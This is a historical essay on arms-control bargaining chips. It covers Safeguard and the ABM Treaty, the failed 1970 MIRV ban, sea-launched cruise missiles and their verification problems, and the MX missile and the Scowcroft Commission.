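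The Pentagon had asked in January 1970 for a renewed commitment to all 12 sites, but Congress would not have funded a system that large. The United States gave up that system in the treaty and kept the right to a small one, which it soon stopped wanting. The trade still benefited the United States, which gave up little in return for a limit on Soviet defences. The Soviet deployment was more advanced, and there was no Soviet equivalent of the Senate to vote it down.

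### Did Safeguard bring about the treaty?

Cooper's case rests mainly on the order of events. Moscow refused limits in 1967, Washington then pressed ahead with missile defences and MIRVs, and within five years the two sides had a treaty. He adds that Gorbachev's rise, which sceptics use to explain the agreements of the 1980s, cannot explain the 1972 treaty. He fairly calls the evidence circumstantial.

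The sequence of events supports his argument in some ways better than he shows. Johnson held back in the first half of 1967 and could not get a date for talks. He then approved Sentinel, Senate votes protected its funding, and two months after those votes Moscow was ready to start, although neither of the conflicts that Kosygin had cited was settled. Advocates of restraint have to explain this timing. But it is evidence for the effect of Sentinel rather than Safeguard, which did not exist until the following year. At most, Safeguard helped to keep Moscow at the table or improve the terms.

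Nitze had hoped to trade limits on Safeguard for cuts in heavy Soviet missiles, but he did not get the cuts. The briefing notes of May 1972 presented the accompanying Interim Agreement as a gain because it interrupted Soviet programmes but not American ones. Kenneth Rush, the deputy defense secretary, called the missile defence a "catalyst" for the agreements after visiting the North Dakota site that September. He was not a neutral judge, but his claim is modest enough to be plausible.

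Woolf accepts that nobody can rerun the negotiations without Safeguard, but she doubts that it was decisive, partly because Soviet leaders could see how thin its support was. This was no secret. Canada Declassified's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment* describes a cable in which the Canadian ambassador, five weeks before the 1969 vote, predicted a result of perhaps 51–49. Nitze thought Safeguard valuable, but he agreed with Woolf on this point. According to *America’s Cold Warrior*, he regarded the Soviets as close observers of American politics who adjusted their tactics accordingly.

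Woolf also suggests that Moscow had its own worries about the cost and feasibility of missile defence. Kosygin's words support her on cost. He called defences expensive in his talk with the British, and he told Johnson over lunch at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes and had a difficult three-year budget to present. These worries came before Sentinel, so an American programme did not create them, though the prospect of a race in defences could have made them worse. The evidence on feasibility is more indirect. Nitze called Galosh rudimentary in 1969, but that was an American's opinion.

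By January 1970, Smith had reported to Nixon that Soviet thinking about defences was also changing. After the talks opened in November 1969, Nitze's first impression was that Moscow might be moving towards proposing no missile defences at all. He thought a freeze could suit the Soviet side because the United States had built nothing comparable to Galosh. Both reports came months before August 1970, when the administration told senators that the negotiations depended on a third and fourth site. The expansion therefore cannot have caused the change in Soviet thinking, which had already begun, although refusing to fund it might still have led Moscow to harden its terms, as the State Department feared.

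Cooper himself gives another explanation for the change. He argues that governments like to freeze a competition when they are ahead and dislike it when they are catching up. In 1967 the Soviet Union was behind in offensive missiles and ahead in defences, so Johnson's proposal would have locked in its offensive disadvantage and removed its defensive lead. As the Soviet missile force grew, a freeze on offensive weapons became less of a disadvantage to Moscow, whatever happened to the American missile defence site in North Dakota. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), a Russian account, Nazarkin also observes that the two sides' positions on missile defence had reversed by the 1980s.

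Safeguard probably helped secure the treaty, because Moscow valued a limit on American defences. The evidence that having a programme under way helped is stronger than the evidence that expanding it did. It doesn't show whether research alone, which 49 senators preferred in 1969, would have been enough.

### How the five conditions fared

Moscow had reason to believe that the United States would build part of the programme without a treaty. Congress had funded the first two sites and then more, so a small defence was likely, but the full twelve sites were not. A small defence would have done the Soviet Union limited harm, because a few sites guarding silos would not have protected American cities from retaliation. A larger system might have, and the treaty addressed that danger by banning a nationwide defence.

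The condition least well met was that the rival must have no cheap response. McNamara had infuriated Kosygin by saying that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. If he was right, Moscow could have answered Safeguard cheaply by adding missiles and warheads. A deal was still attractive because the United States could answer Galosh in the same way, and both governments would then have paid for defences that did not work and for the extra missiles needed to defeat them.

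Verification was comparatively easy because interceptor sites and their radars are large and stay in one place. The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with doubts about compliance. An older account republished by Russian Life (2008) reports that in every case the United States had raised there by the time of writing, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. But Weapons and Warfare notes that the Soviet Union later built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in direct violation of the treaty.

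This case differed from others because the United States was willing to trade the system away. The Christian Science Monitor's contributor found it instructive that the only bargaining chip ever traded was one that Congress and the public had strongly resisted funding. Their opposition weakened the threat to build Safeguard, but it also made the promise to stop believable and left the Nixon administration with little to lose by signing. If the Senate had backed Safeguard by 80 votes to 20, Moscow would have taken the programme more seriously, but an American president would have found it much harder to give up.

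## A weapon the rival copied: multiple warheads and the ban not reached in 1970

The talks that produced the ABM Treaty put no limit on MIRVs. When they opened in November 1969, the United States had been testing MIRVs for over a year and the Soviet Union had not begun, so Washington seemed to have a valuable bargaining chip. It kept the weapon, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on larger missiles of its own.

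### Why MIRVs in silos reward a first strike

MIRVs give the side that strikes first an advantage even if many warheads miss. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all its missiles has none left, while its rival still has about 300.

Now suppose each missile carries three warheads. The attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 667 missiles. About 9 per cent of the silos survive, which leaves the rival with 90 missiles and 270 warheads. The attacker still has 333 missiles and 999 warheads.

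The victim's own MIRVs don't protect it, because the attack destroys them along with their missiles. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, quotes the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who called MIRVs in silos a "good killer, but not a good survivor". The danger is much smaller at sea. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that advocates of stability regard missile submarines as stabilising because other weapons have little chance of destroying them.

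### What Washington wanted MIRVs for

President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965. According to Kieninger, officials justified it as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which could not cope with so many warheads at once, and as a cheap way to add firepower. The United States had stopped building ICBMs at 1,054. MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads on those missiles, covering more targets without new silos. McNamara and the State Department opposed the programme because they expected it to push the Soviet Union into developing MIRVs too. The military chiefs pressed for it, and the first flight test took place in August 1968.

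The evidence that anyone defended MIRVs as a bargaining chip is mixed. Scoville claimed that after the ABM Treaty had kept Soviet defences small and removed the original reason for MIRVs, the Defense Department argued that the weapons would help persuade Moscow to agree to ban them. He gave no source, and by the time of the treaty the United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years.

Private records from 1969 and 1970 show that the Nixon administration wanted to keep MIRVs, not trade them away. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union keep its missile defence around Moscow, because it would then "be easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress". Kissinger wanted MIRVs to offset the 200 to 300 missiles that the Soviet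 Union was adding each year, according to Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

### Two offers that did not meet

Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, did want to trade. In mid-1969 he proposed a package, "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that an agreement leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon refused to let him present the package to the Soviet delegation, or even raise MIRVs in the first round of talks. The Soviet delegates did not raise them either.

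The Senate was more enthusiastic. Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, had urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for his resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The Senate had split 50–50 the year before in a vote on an actual programme, Safeguard, whereas Brooke's resolution cut no funding and did not bind the president.

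Government officials also pressed for a ban. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) told his State Department superiors that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. Two weeks later Nixon ordered four options for the Vienna talks, and three of them permitted MIRVs (State Department, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*).

The ban that the Americans offered in Vienna in April 1970, and the Soviet counter-offer, differed on every point except deployment.

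| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

The American offer focused on tests because satellites and radar could observe them. But the United States had nearly finished its tests, so a test ban would mainly have stopped the Soviet Union. In an interview held by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, a member of the American delegation called the offer unacceptable on its face. He said the United States could have manufactured "thousands and thousands of MIRVs quite legally" and stored them, while the Soviet Union could not have tested one.

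The Soviet offer had the opposite fault. It would have let Soviet engineers finish developing MIRVs and relied on a ban on production, which takes place inside factories. Once a country has tested a MIRV, a missile in its silo looks much the same from above whether it carries one warhead or three. The White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* blamed the failure on the Soviet choice of "essentially unverifiable activities", meaning production and deployment. Yet in the same sentence, it listed deployment among the "most verifiable" activities when describing the American offer.

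An obvious compromise was to ban all three activities. The delegate recalled that the Americans in Vienna asked to add a production ban to their offer while keeping the inspection demand, and that Washington refused. The refusal is hard to justify. A production ban is difficult to check, but a country that cannot test MIRVs has little to produce, so Washington would mainly have given up its own stockpile.

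Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna. Kissinger partly supports this in his memoirs, where he writes that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". The inspection demand was also broader than counting warheads required. Krepon notes on Arms Control Wonk that the Americans wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, limit their improvement and have early-warning radars dismantled.

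The Pentagon had a more respectable reason for some of these terms. Its planners doubted that they could reliably monitor Soviet missile defences. If Moscow secretly adapted anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads, a MIRV ban would have deprived the United States of its best means of overwhelming them. But Kissinger's scientific advisers and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran of several administrations, thought that American intelligence could safely monitor bans on both MIRVs and missile defences without inspectors.

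By May 1970, little time remained to agree on a ban that relied on monitoring tests. That month Smith asked for more freedom to explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. In June McCloy warned Nixon that a renunciation of MIRVs might not be negotiable later if it was separated from the rest of the package. The Air Force began putting the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into silos that month. Kieninger's date of 1971 or 1972 for the first deployment is too late for this missile.

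### The Soviet catch-up

For a while the American lead in warheads looked secure. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to reassure Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, about the new limits on missiles. He explained that the 1,710 American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviets. Kissinger told senators the same month that the lead would last through the five-year Interim Agreement even if Moscow deployed MIRVs.

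By the following spring Kissinger was much less comfortable. He told Nixon that whether to limit MIRVs was the "central and most difficult issue" in the new round of talks, according to the Office of the Historian. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, from April 1973, he gave Nixon three options for a trade. The first would have stopped all American MIRVs and the planned Trident submarine if the Soviet Union deployed no MIRVs. The second would have allowed each side MIRVs on an equal number of its lighter ICBMs and none on heavy ones. The third would have kept MIRVs off Soviet ICBMs and left the American advantage in place.

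Kissinger took a version of the third option to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, in May, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. In private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Soviet MIRV tests began that summer. By 1974 Kissinger was considering giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident programme in exchange for Soviet restraint, which would have meant trading away another bargaining chip to undo the effects of keeping MIRVs.

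In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed in Vladivostok that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. Scoville pointed out that the Soviet Union had none in service at the time, so the ceiling authorised a build-up. Kieninger dates the first Soviet deployments to that year. The new Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the Minuteman III, which had three. The SS-19 carried six, and the heavy SS-18 carried eight, or ten in later versions.

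The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and some American intelligence estimates projected that it would have as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Americans began to fear a "window of vulnerability", years when Soviet missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force on the ground. This fear became the main argument for the MX missile, but it may have been exaggerated. Kieninger cites an article on these projections by the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, whose title refers to the window of vulnerability "that wasn't".

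Kissinger came to regret the outcome. He told a press briefing on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that if the two countries could have avoided developing MIRVs, "we would both be better off". Krepon, who quotes both remarks on Arms Control Wonk, doubts that the problem was a lack of thought. Kissinger knew the risk and judged the lead worth having. His aide Laurence Lynn had warned him that 400 Soviet SS-9 missiles might one day send 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman silos. A year later, on 13 July 1970, Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum on the danger to American silos once the Soviet Union acquired MIRVs.

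### Would Moscow have accepted a ban?

Kissinger defended himself by saying that the Soviet Union had not wanted a ban on multiple warheads. He wrote in 1983 that Soviet negotiators "ignored our hints to open the subject". But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, remembered Kissinger teasing him that the Soviets were "very smart indeed to suggest banning something you don't have". If Dobrynin's memory was accurate, Kissinger knew that the Soviets had suggested a ban at least once.

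There are better reasons for doubt. Moscow had turned down an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was behind in the arms race. By June 1969, the CIA had detected what it took to be the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. And the Soviet offer in Vienna would have allowed testing, where the Soviet Union most needed to catch up. Brezhnev's refusal in 1973 is weaker evidence, because the offer he rejected would have let the United States keep MIRVs on its ICBMs.

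The evidence on the other side is mostly testimony. The delegate interviewed by WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban. They understood that a ban would leave only the United States with a tested MIRV, but thought the benefits would justify it. This is one man's memory of what officials believed their leaders would do, so it is weak evidence on its own. Kieninger, who calls 1969 a "unique window of opportunity", works from American records and concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's package.

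A ban was probably easier to reach in 1969 than in 1970. By June 1969 the United States had flown only seven tests of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. Each successful test made a freeze more favorable to the United States. By the summer of 1970 the American tests were complete, so a ban on tests alone would have given Moscow little, and only a ban that also covered production and deployment still made sense.

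Washington never made such an offer, perhaps because it feared that Moscow would accept. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that American governments kept improving their nuclear forces during arms control to win over hawks at home and reassure nervous allies. A president who gave up both missile defence and MIRVs would have had little to offer either group.

The bargaining-chip argument has a problem whether or not Moscow would have accepted a full ban. If Moscow would have accepted, the United States had a valuable chip and chose not to trade it. If Moscow would have refused because it was behind, the American lead that was supposed to provide leverage was the obstacle to a deal.

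### A lead of about four years

The argument requires that the rival be unable to match the weapon cheaply. MIRVs stopped meeting this condition within a few years. The Soviet Union began testing them about five years after the United States did, and began deploying them about four years after the first American deployment. It already had large missiles with room for several warheads, so it did not have to start from scratch. Washington had an advantage during those years but was not willing to trade it away. When it did seek a trade in 1973, Moscow was only months from its first tests and had little reason to make concessions in return for limits on a weapon it was about to have.

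Matching also did more damage here than in the simple bargaining example, where two equal weapons cancel out and the governments lose only what they spent. MIRVs do not cancel out, because each side's missiles threaten the other's silos without protecting its own. Kissinger saw this by March 1973, when he told a colleague that having equal numbers "just makes it a first strike world again".

START II would have banned MIRVs on ICBMs, but it never took effect. The United States removed them from its own ICBMs anyway, cutting every Minuteman III to a single warhead by 2014, though it kept the means to put more back on some of them. Russia has kept several warheads on much of its land-based missile force, including the newer Yars. The American cut was useful even without a Russian one, because an attacker that has to send two warheads at each silo now destroys one warhead with them instead of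 three.

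## A weapon that could not be counted: the sea-launched cruise missile

Satellites could count the silos that held many MIRVed missiles, even though the number of warheads on each missile was hidden. The long-range sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM), which the United States began to develop in 1972, fitted into a submarine's torpedo tube and needed no silo. Nobody could tell from the outside what its range was or whether its warhead was nuclear. American officials wanted it partly as a bargaining chip, but then found that neither side knew how to verify an agreement to limit it.

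### A programme meant to last a year

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed the sea-launched cruise missile in June 1972, within a month of the signing of SALT I. New strategic weapons usually followed a long debate about whether they were needed and how many to build, but Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, writes that this one arrived abruptly, without a convincing military rationale. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match the Soviet build-up. John Foster, his director of research, feared that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might one day stop ballistic warheads, and thought a small, low-flying weapon would make retaliation more certain.

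The bargaining rationale was more specific. The Soviet navy already had cruise missiles that it could in principle fire at American coastal cities. Moscow had apparently refused to discuss them early in SALT I, and American officials concluded that it had little reason to reconsider while the United States had nothing comparable. The plan was to trade like for like, which Schelling's reasoning supports. But Huisken thinks the Soviet missiles were only a marginal threat, so the trade would have removed little danger.

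The two sides may also have come close to agreeing on a ban before the American programme existed. At a Senate hearing on the 1974 budget, Senator Hughes asked whether Moscow had tentatively accepted, in late 1970, a mutual ban on developing strategic cruise missiles. The Defense Department replied only that the two governments had discussed cruise missiles of intercontinental range.

Some people in the Navy did not expect the programme to last. In June 1972, a captain on the naval staff called Walter Locke, the officer who went on to run it, and told him to "do the right thing" with the programme's money. According to Engel in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, the captain meant that Locke should spend it on work the Navy could use afterwards, because the Pentagon expected to drop the missile after a year. Engel adds that many saw the missile as a SALT bargaining chip that made hawks in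 Congress feel good.

Kissinger's role is less clear. *Cruise Missiles* (Michael Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes a 1977 interview in which William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, recalled describing the new technology to Kissinger at a National Security Council meeting and getting his approval to go ahead. Clements joined the Pentagon in 1973, so he cannot have been describing the original request. The article says that Nixon and Kissinger wanted leverage after doing poorly in SALT I, but in the quoted passage Clements talks about guidance, propulsion and electronics, not about a trade.

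### Civilians wanted it before the admirals did

Most of the armed services did not want the missile at first. Engel reports that carrier admirals saw a long-range anti-ship missile as a threat to their aircraft's role, and that submariners complained about losing space for torpedoes. The Air Force resisted the air-launched version, and the Army refused to develop the ground-launched one. Clements, who was looking for programmes that would give the United States leverage, became the missile's strongest advocate. He would not approve another new class of ship unless it carried the missile, by then called the Tomahawk.

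Some naval officers, led by Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy until 1974, did want a long-range weapon for use against other ships. In 1973 the missile's supporters in the Navy admitted that they had no urgent need for an anti-ship version, but argued that it would cost little extra once the nuclear programme had paid for most of the development. The Navy then kept the anti-ship work behind the nuclear work, partly to avoid alarming the carrier officers.

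The conventional version gave the missile supporters who had no interest in trading it away. Money approved for the nuclear missile also paid for a conventional one that looked the same, so any limit on the first was likely to restrict the second. By 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was resisting concessions on cruise missiles because he expected them to have a large conventional role. European allies were also becoming interested in a ground-launched version.

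Soviet concern grew at about the same time. The first public Soviet reaction that Huisken found was an article in the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* on 30 May 1974, which concluded that American plans for the missile were "by no means just talk". He tentatively suggests that Moscow had until then dismissed the missile as a bargaining chip and refused to react. If he is right, the missile became useful in the talks only once it no longer looked like a bargaining chip, and by then Washington was less willing to give it up.

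### The deal Kissinger brought back from Moscow

The 1974 Vladivostok agreement also counted some long-range missiles carried by bombers, and the two sides soon disagreed about whether this included cruise missiles. The Soviets said it did, while the Americans said they had meant only ballistic missiles. Huisken finds the Soviet reading more convincing, since the United States was not developing a long-range ballistic missile for its bombers.

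Sea-launched cruise missiles then became something to trade for looser limits on air-launched ones. A paper prepared for a National Security Council meeting in July 1975 (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975) argued that only the air-launched version was strategically important to the United States. Washington might therefore get what it wanted on that version by accepting the Soviet proposal to limit sea- and land-launched missiles to a range of 600 kilometres.

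When Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976, the Soviet side offered to allow air-launched cruise missiles with ranges up to 2,500 kilometres if each aircraft carrying them counted as a MIRVed missile, and to cut the Vladivostok ceiling from 2,400 launchers to about 2,200. In return it wanted to ban sea- and land-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres and to leave the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, out of the count. Kissinger held out for 25 surface ships with ten cruise missile launchers each.

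Accounts of the tentative deal differ. Huisken cites a newspaper report that it would have banned the longer-range missiles at sea altogether. The Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine force, says the deal would have kept them off submarines but allowed ten Tomahawks on each of ten cruisers. A government paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes a proposal to put 25 surface ships and 275 Backfires under a separate limit. Even the most generous version would have left the Navy with a small force.

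The missile gave Kissinger leverage. According to minutes at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, he told colleagues that month that Ambassador Dobrynin saw no possibility of Moscow accepting the American rule for counting MIRVs unless cruise missiles were dealt with too. The rule counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, which avoided the need to look inside silos. The cruise missile, though still in development, might therefore have helped the United States win Soviet acceptance of a way to police MIRVed missiles that were already deployed.

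But the Defense Department objected to the package, and Ford was running against Reagan for the Republican nomination. In February Washington proposed leaving cruise missiles and the Backfire to a later treaty. Moscow answered in March that every long-range cruise missile on a ship or submarine must count against the overall ceiling. According to a record at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ford later complained to his advisers that cruise missiles and the Backfire had stopped any progress since Vladivostok.

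### Why satellites could not police a limit

Earlier agreements had limited large objects that were fixed in place or took years to build, such as silos and missile submarines. The Tomahawk was about six metres long and 53 centimetres across. A government could store it in a shed and fire it from a torpedo tube, so counting tubes did not show how many missiles there were.

According to Huisken, the US Navy had about 100 attack submarines in service, under construction or planned, and talked of putting two or three nuclear cruise missiles on each, or 200 to 300 in all. But each submarine could carry more than 20 and would look the same however many it carried, so a Soviet planner who assumed the worst had to allow for over 2,000.

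Range was no easier to establish. It depends on the engine and on how much fuel the missile carries, and a test flight shows only how far the missile flew in that test. A nuclear warhead is also lighter than a useful conventional one, which leaves more room for fuel in the same body. Negotiators also had trouble defining range, because a cruise missile can take an indirect route around mountains and air defences. When they discussed a limit of 2,500 kilometres for air-launched missiles, Washington wanted the limit to apply to the straight-line distance to the target. The Pentagon reportedly wanted the missile to be able to fly up to 3,750 kilometres to cover that distance.

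Nuclear and conventional Tomahawks could look identical, so an inspector who had counted every missile in a fleet would still not know how many were nuclear. Finding out meant going aboard, but the US Navy refused to confirm or deny whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and neither navy wanted foreign officers inside its submarines. This is the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

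The range and warhead of an air-launched cruise missile were just as hard to see from outside, but these missiles were carried by aircraft, which are large and sit on known airfields. The two governments agreed to make the aircraft that carried cruise missiles visibly different from the rest, so they could count those aircraft and assume how many missiles each one carried. A similar rule at sea would have had to treat every ship that could carry a long-range missile as if it did, including ships armed only with conventional weapons.

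American officials had foreseen some of this, and some of them welcomed it. Early in the programme, they argued that verification problems would probably keep strategic cruise missiles out of SALT permanently. They also pointed out that a few missiles on a few submarines would force Moscow to prepare for many more. These were reasons to build the weapon, but they undercut the claim that the United States was building it as a bargaining chip.

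### A limit that expired before it mattered

By 1977 the negotiators had found a way around the dispute by putting the hardest questions into a short protocol attached to SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Under the protocol, neither side could deploy sea- or ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres until 31 December 1981, though both could test them to any range. In December 1978 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had insisted that the limits apply whether the missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads, and the Americans agreed. Neither side then had to tell the two kinds apart. The limits also covered the anti-ship missile that the US Navy wanted, which had a planned range of 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres).

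Washington could accept this because the restriction was temporary. American officials said the United States could not have broken the limit during those years, and the nuclear Tomahawk did not enter service until 1984. Moscow had sought a lasting ban on long-range missiles at sea but got only a pause in deployments that were not yet due. The Senate never approved the treaty, so the pause had no legal force.

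This looks like an American bargaining success, but the dispute helped delay SALT II for more than four years, while the Soviet Union deployed MIRVed missiles in large numbers. Huisken writes that the cruise missile "wove a tortuous and destructive path" through the negotiations, and doubts that anyone who proposed it for leverage expected it to stop the talks repeatedly. By late 1982 the United States planned to buy over 8,500 long-range cruise missiles of all kinds, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

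The Soviet Union also built its own sea-launched cruise missiles. American officials had claimed a ten-year lead and estimated that a decent defence against air-launched cruise missiles would cost Moscow some $60 billion, nearly ten times what the missiles cost. Huisken thought this overstated, because the Soviet Union was already improving its defences against bombers. It could also copy the weapon. The United States had cut its own air defences almost to nothing, and many Americans lived near the coast. He found no evidence that the prospect of both sides having such missiles had influenced the American decision. By the late 1980s, the Naval Submarine League was describing two new Soviet long-range cruise missiles for submarines, one of which fitted a standard torpedo tube.

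### The Black Sea experiment and the START declarations

The argument resumed in the START talks. Moscow wanted binding limits on nuclear SLCMs, while Washington objected that nobody could verify such limits without intolerable inspections. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two sides agreed in principle that a separate agreement could cover these missiles. In December 1987, they agreed to keep the missiles outside the treaty's main ceilings and to keep looking for a way to verify a limit.

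On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried out one method of detecting nuclear warheads aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored near Yalta on the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had arranged access. The ship carried a cruise missile with a real nuclear warhead, and the visitors knew which launch tube held it. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the American team used a portable germanium detector that could tell those energies apart, placing it on the outside of the tube.

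The detector picked up both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The American scientists calculated that it could probably have identified them from about four metres away. A Soviet team flew a neutron detector past the ship in a helicopter and detected the warhead from several tens of metres away.

The experiment answered the objection that inspectors would have to open a missile to tell whether it was nuclear. The gamma-ray readings also did not reveal the warhead's detailed design, which weakened the argument about secrecy. But the conditions were favourable, because nobody had tried to shield the warhead and the scientists did not have to search for it. A navy that wanted to cheat could surround a warhead with absorbing material, or keep it ashore until the inspectors had left. Taking readings from four metres also required inspectors to go aboard, and a helicopter would be of little use for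 inspecting a submerged submarine. The method could help confirm a cooperative navy's declarations, but it could not have found a hidden stock.

The United States still refused inspections at sea, so the two governments settled for promises. When they signed START in July 1991, each agreed to declare every year how many nuclear SLCMs with ranges above 600 kilometres it planned to deploy over the next five years, and to deploy no more than 880. The governments called these declarations "politically binding", meaning that the declarations were outside the treaty and not subject to inspection. The ceiling was also higher than the roughly 760 nuclear Tomahawks that the US Navy had planned to buy, so it required no cut in the American programme.

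### Withdrawal, retirement and a new missile

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush unilaterally ordered the nuclear Tomahawks off American ships, as part of a wider withdrawal that Gorbachev soon reciprocated. The Navy kept the missiles in storage. In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki to explore measures on nuclear SLCMs, separately from the START III talks, as the Naval Submarine League reported, but no agreement followed. The Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire the nuclear Tomahawk, and the Navy had done so by 2013. By then the conventional Tomahawk, originally a secondary project, had become one of the Navy's most heavily used weapons.

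The first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear SLCM in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review and openly presented it as a bargaining chip that might give Russia a reason to negotiate seriously about its shorter-range nuclear weapons. It said the United States might reconsider the programme if Russia reduced that arsenal, returned to compliance with its arms control obligations and corrected other destabilising behaviour. These were large concessions to seek in return for a missile that did not exist, and by Hayes's reasoning Russia was unlikely to give up existing weapons for it.

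The Biden administration tried to cancel the missile in 2022, partly because it doubted that the missile alone would provide leverage over Russia's shorter-range weapons. Congress kept funding it and later ordered the Pentagon to have it ready by 2034. In July 2025 a budget law added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for its warhead. Russia now has more reason to believe that the United States will build the missile, but less reason to think that a president could persuade Congress to give it up.

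The Navy intends to put the new missile on attack submarines, which also carry conventional Tomahawks. A treaty that banned only the nuclear missile would again require each side to know which missiles the other's submarines carried.

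## Winning votes by promising a trade: the MX missile

By March 1985 Congress had voted on the MX missile 30 times in 11 years, according to a senator quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1985). Like Safeguard, the MX survived in Congress partly because its supporters presented it as leverage, but only Safeguard became part of a trade that took effect.

Supporters of the MX said its ten warheads were accurate enough to destroy Soviet missile silos, which most existing American missiles could not do. But the Air Force had nowhere safe to put it, because ten warheads in one fixed silo would invite a first strike.

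### The search for a safe base

According to Zwart (2012), the original plan was for 200 missiles in bases that could survive an attack. One scheme would have hidden the missiles among a larger number of shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. The scheme needed so much land that it met strong local opposition, and the Soviet Union might have been able to add warheads as cheaply as the United States could add shelters. Reagan then proposed putting the missiles in existing Minuteman silos, but Congress refused.

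On 22 November 1982 Reagan announced a third plan, known as "dense pack", to place 100 missiles close together near Cheyenne, Wyoming (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, 1983). The first Soviet warhead to explode was supposed to destroy the warheads arriving just behind it, so that most of the missiles would survive. Nobody fully understood this effect, and the plan also needed silos harder than any yet proven. When a reporter told Reagan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed dense pack by three to two, he did not dispute it, but replied that two of the three had preferred the Minuteman silos.

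A 26–26 tie in the House Appropriations Committee preserved the production money, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan plan for MX wins a House committee vote*. Days later, on 7 December, the full House voted 245 to 176 to remove all $988 million (Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*, 1982). Joseph Addabbo, the New York Democrat who led the opposition, recalled that an Air Force briefing on dense pack "went over like a lead balloon". Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted* judged that the House had rejected the basing plan, not Reagan's argument that the country needed the missile.

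In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan responded by asking, "Why should they negotiate seriously when we give up weapon systems voluntarily?" The argument suited his position because a missile that might be traded away did not need a safe base. One House member called the argument "the only decent argument the administration has", according to The Christian Science Monitor.

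### The Scowcroft Commission's package

In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to recommend what to do next. William Clements, who had championed the cruise missile in the 1970s, was a member, and Kissinger was a counsellor. In April the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) recommended putting 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, the plan Congress had already refused.

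This time the plan also called for the United States to design a small missile with a single warhead, soon nicknamed Midgetman, that could move around on a vehicle. The country would also seek arms agreements that encouraged both sides to replace large missiles with small ones, which are less tempting targets.

The commission accepted that the silos were vulnerable but argued that the bombers gave them some protection. If Soviet submarines struck the bomber bases first, the United States could launch its ICBMs before the slower Soviet ICBMs arrived. If the submarines waited so that both attacks landed at once, many of the bombers would have time to take off.

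The commission also called it "illusory" to expect a good agreement on ICBMs if Washington cancelled its only new one. It claimed that the ABM Treaty came about "only because" the United States had kept its missile defence programme going and decided on a limited deployment. The evidence on Safeguard does not support so strong a claim. The commission added that cancelling the MX after spending $5 billion would show a lack of national will, and that the missile would be a hedge if Moscow expanded its defences.

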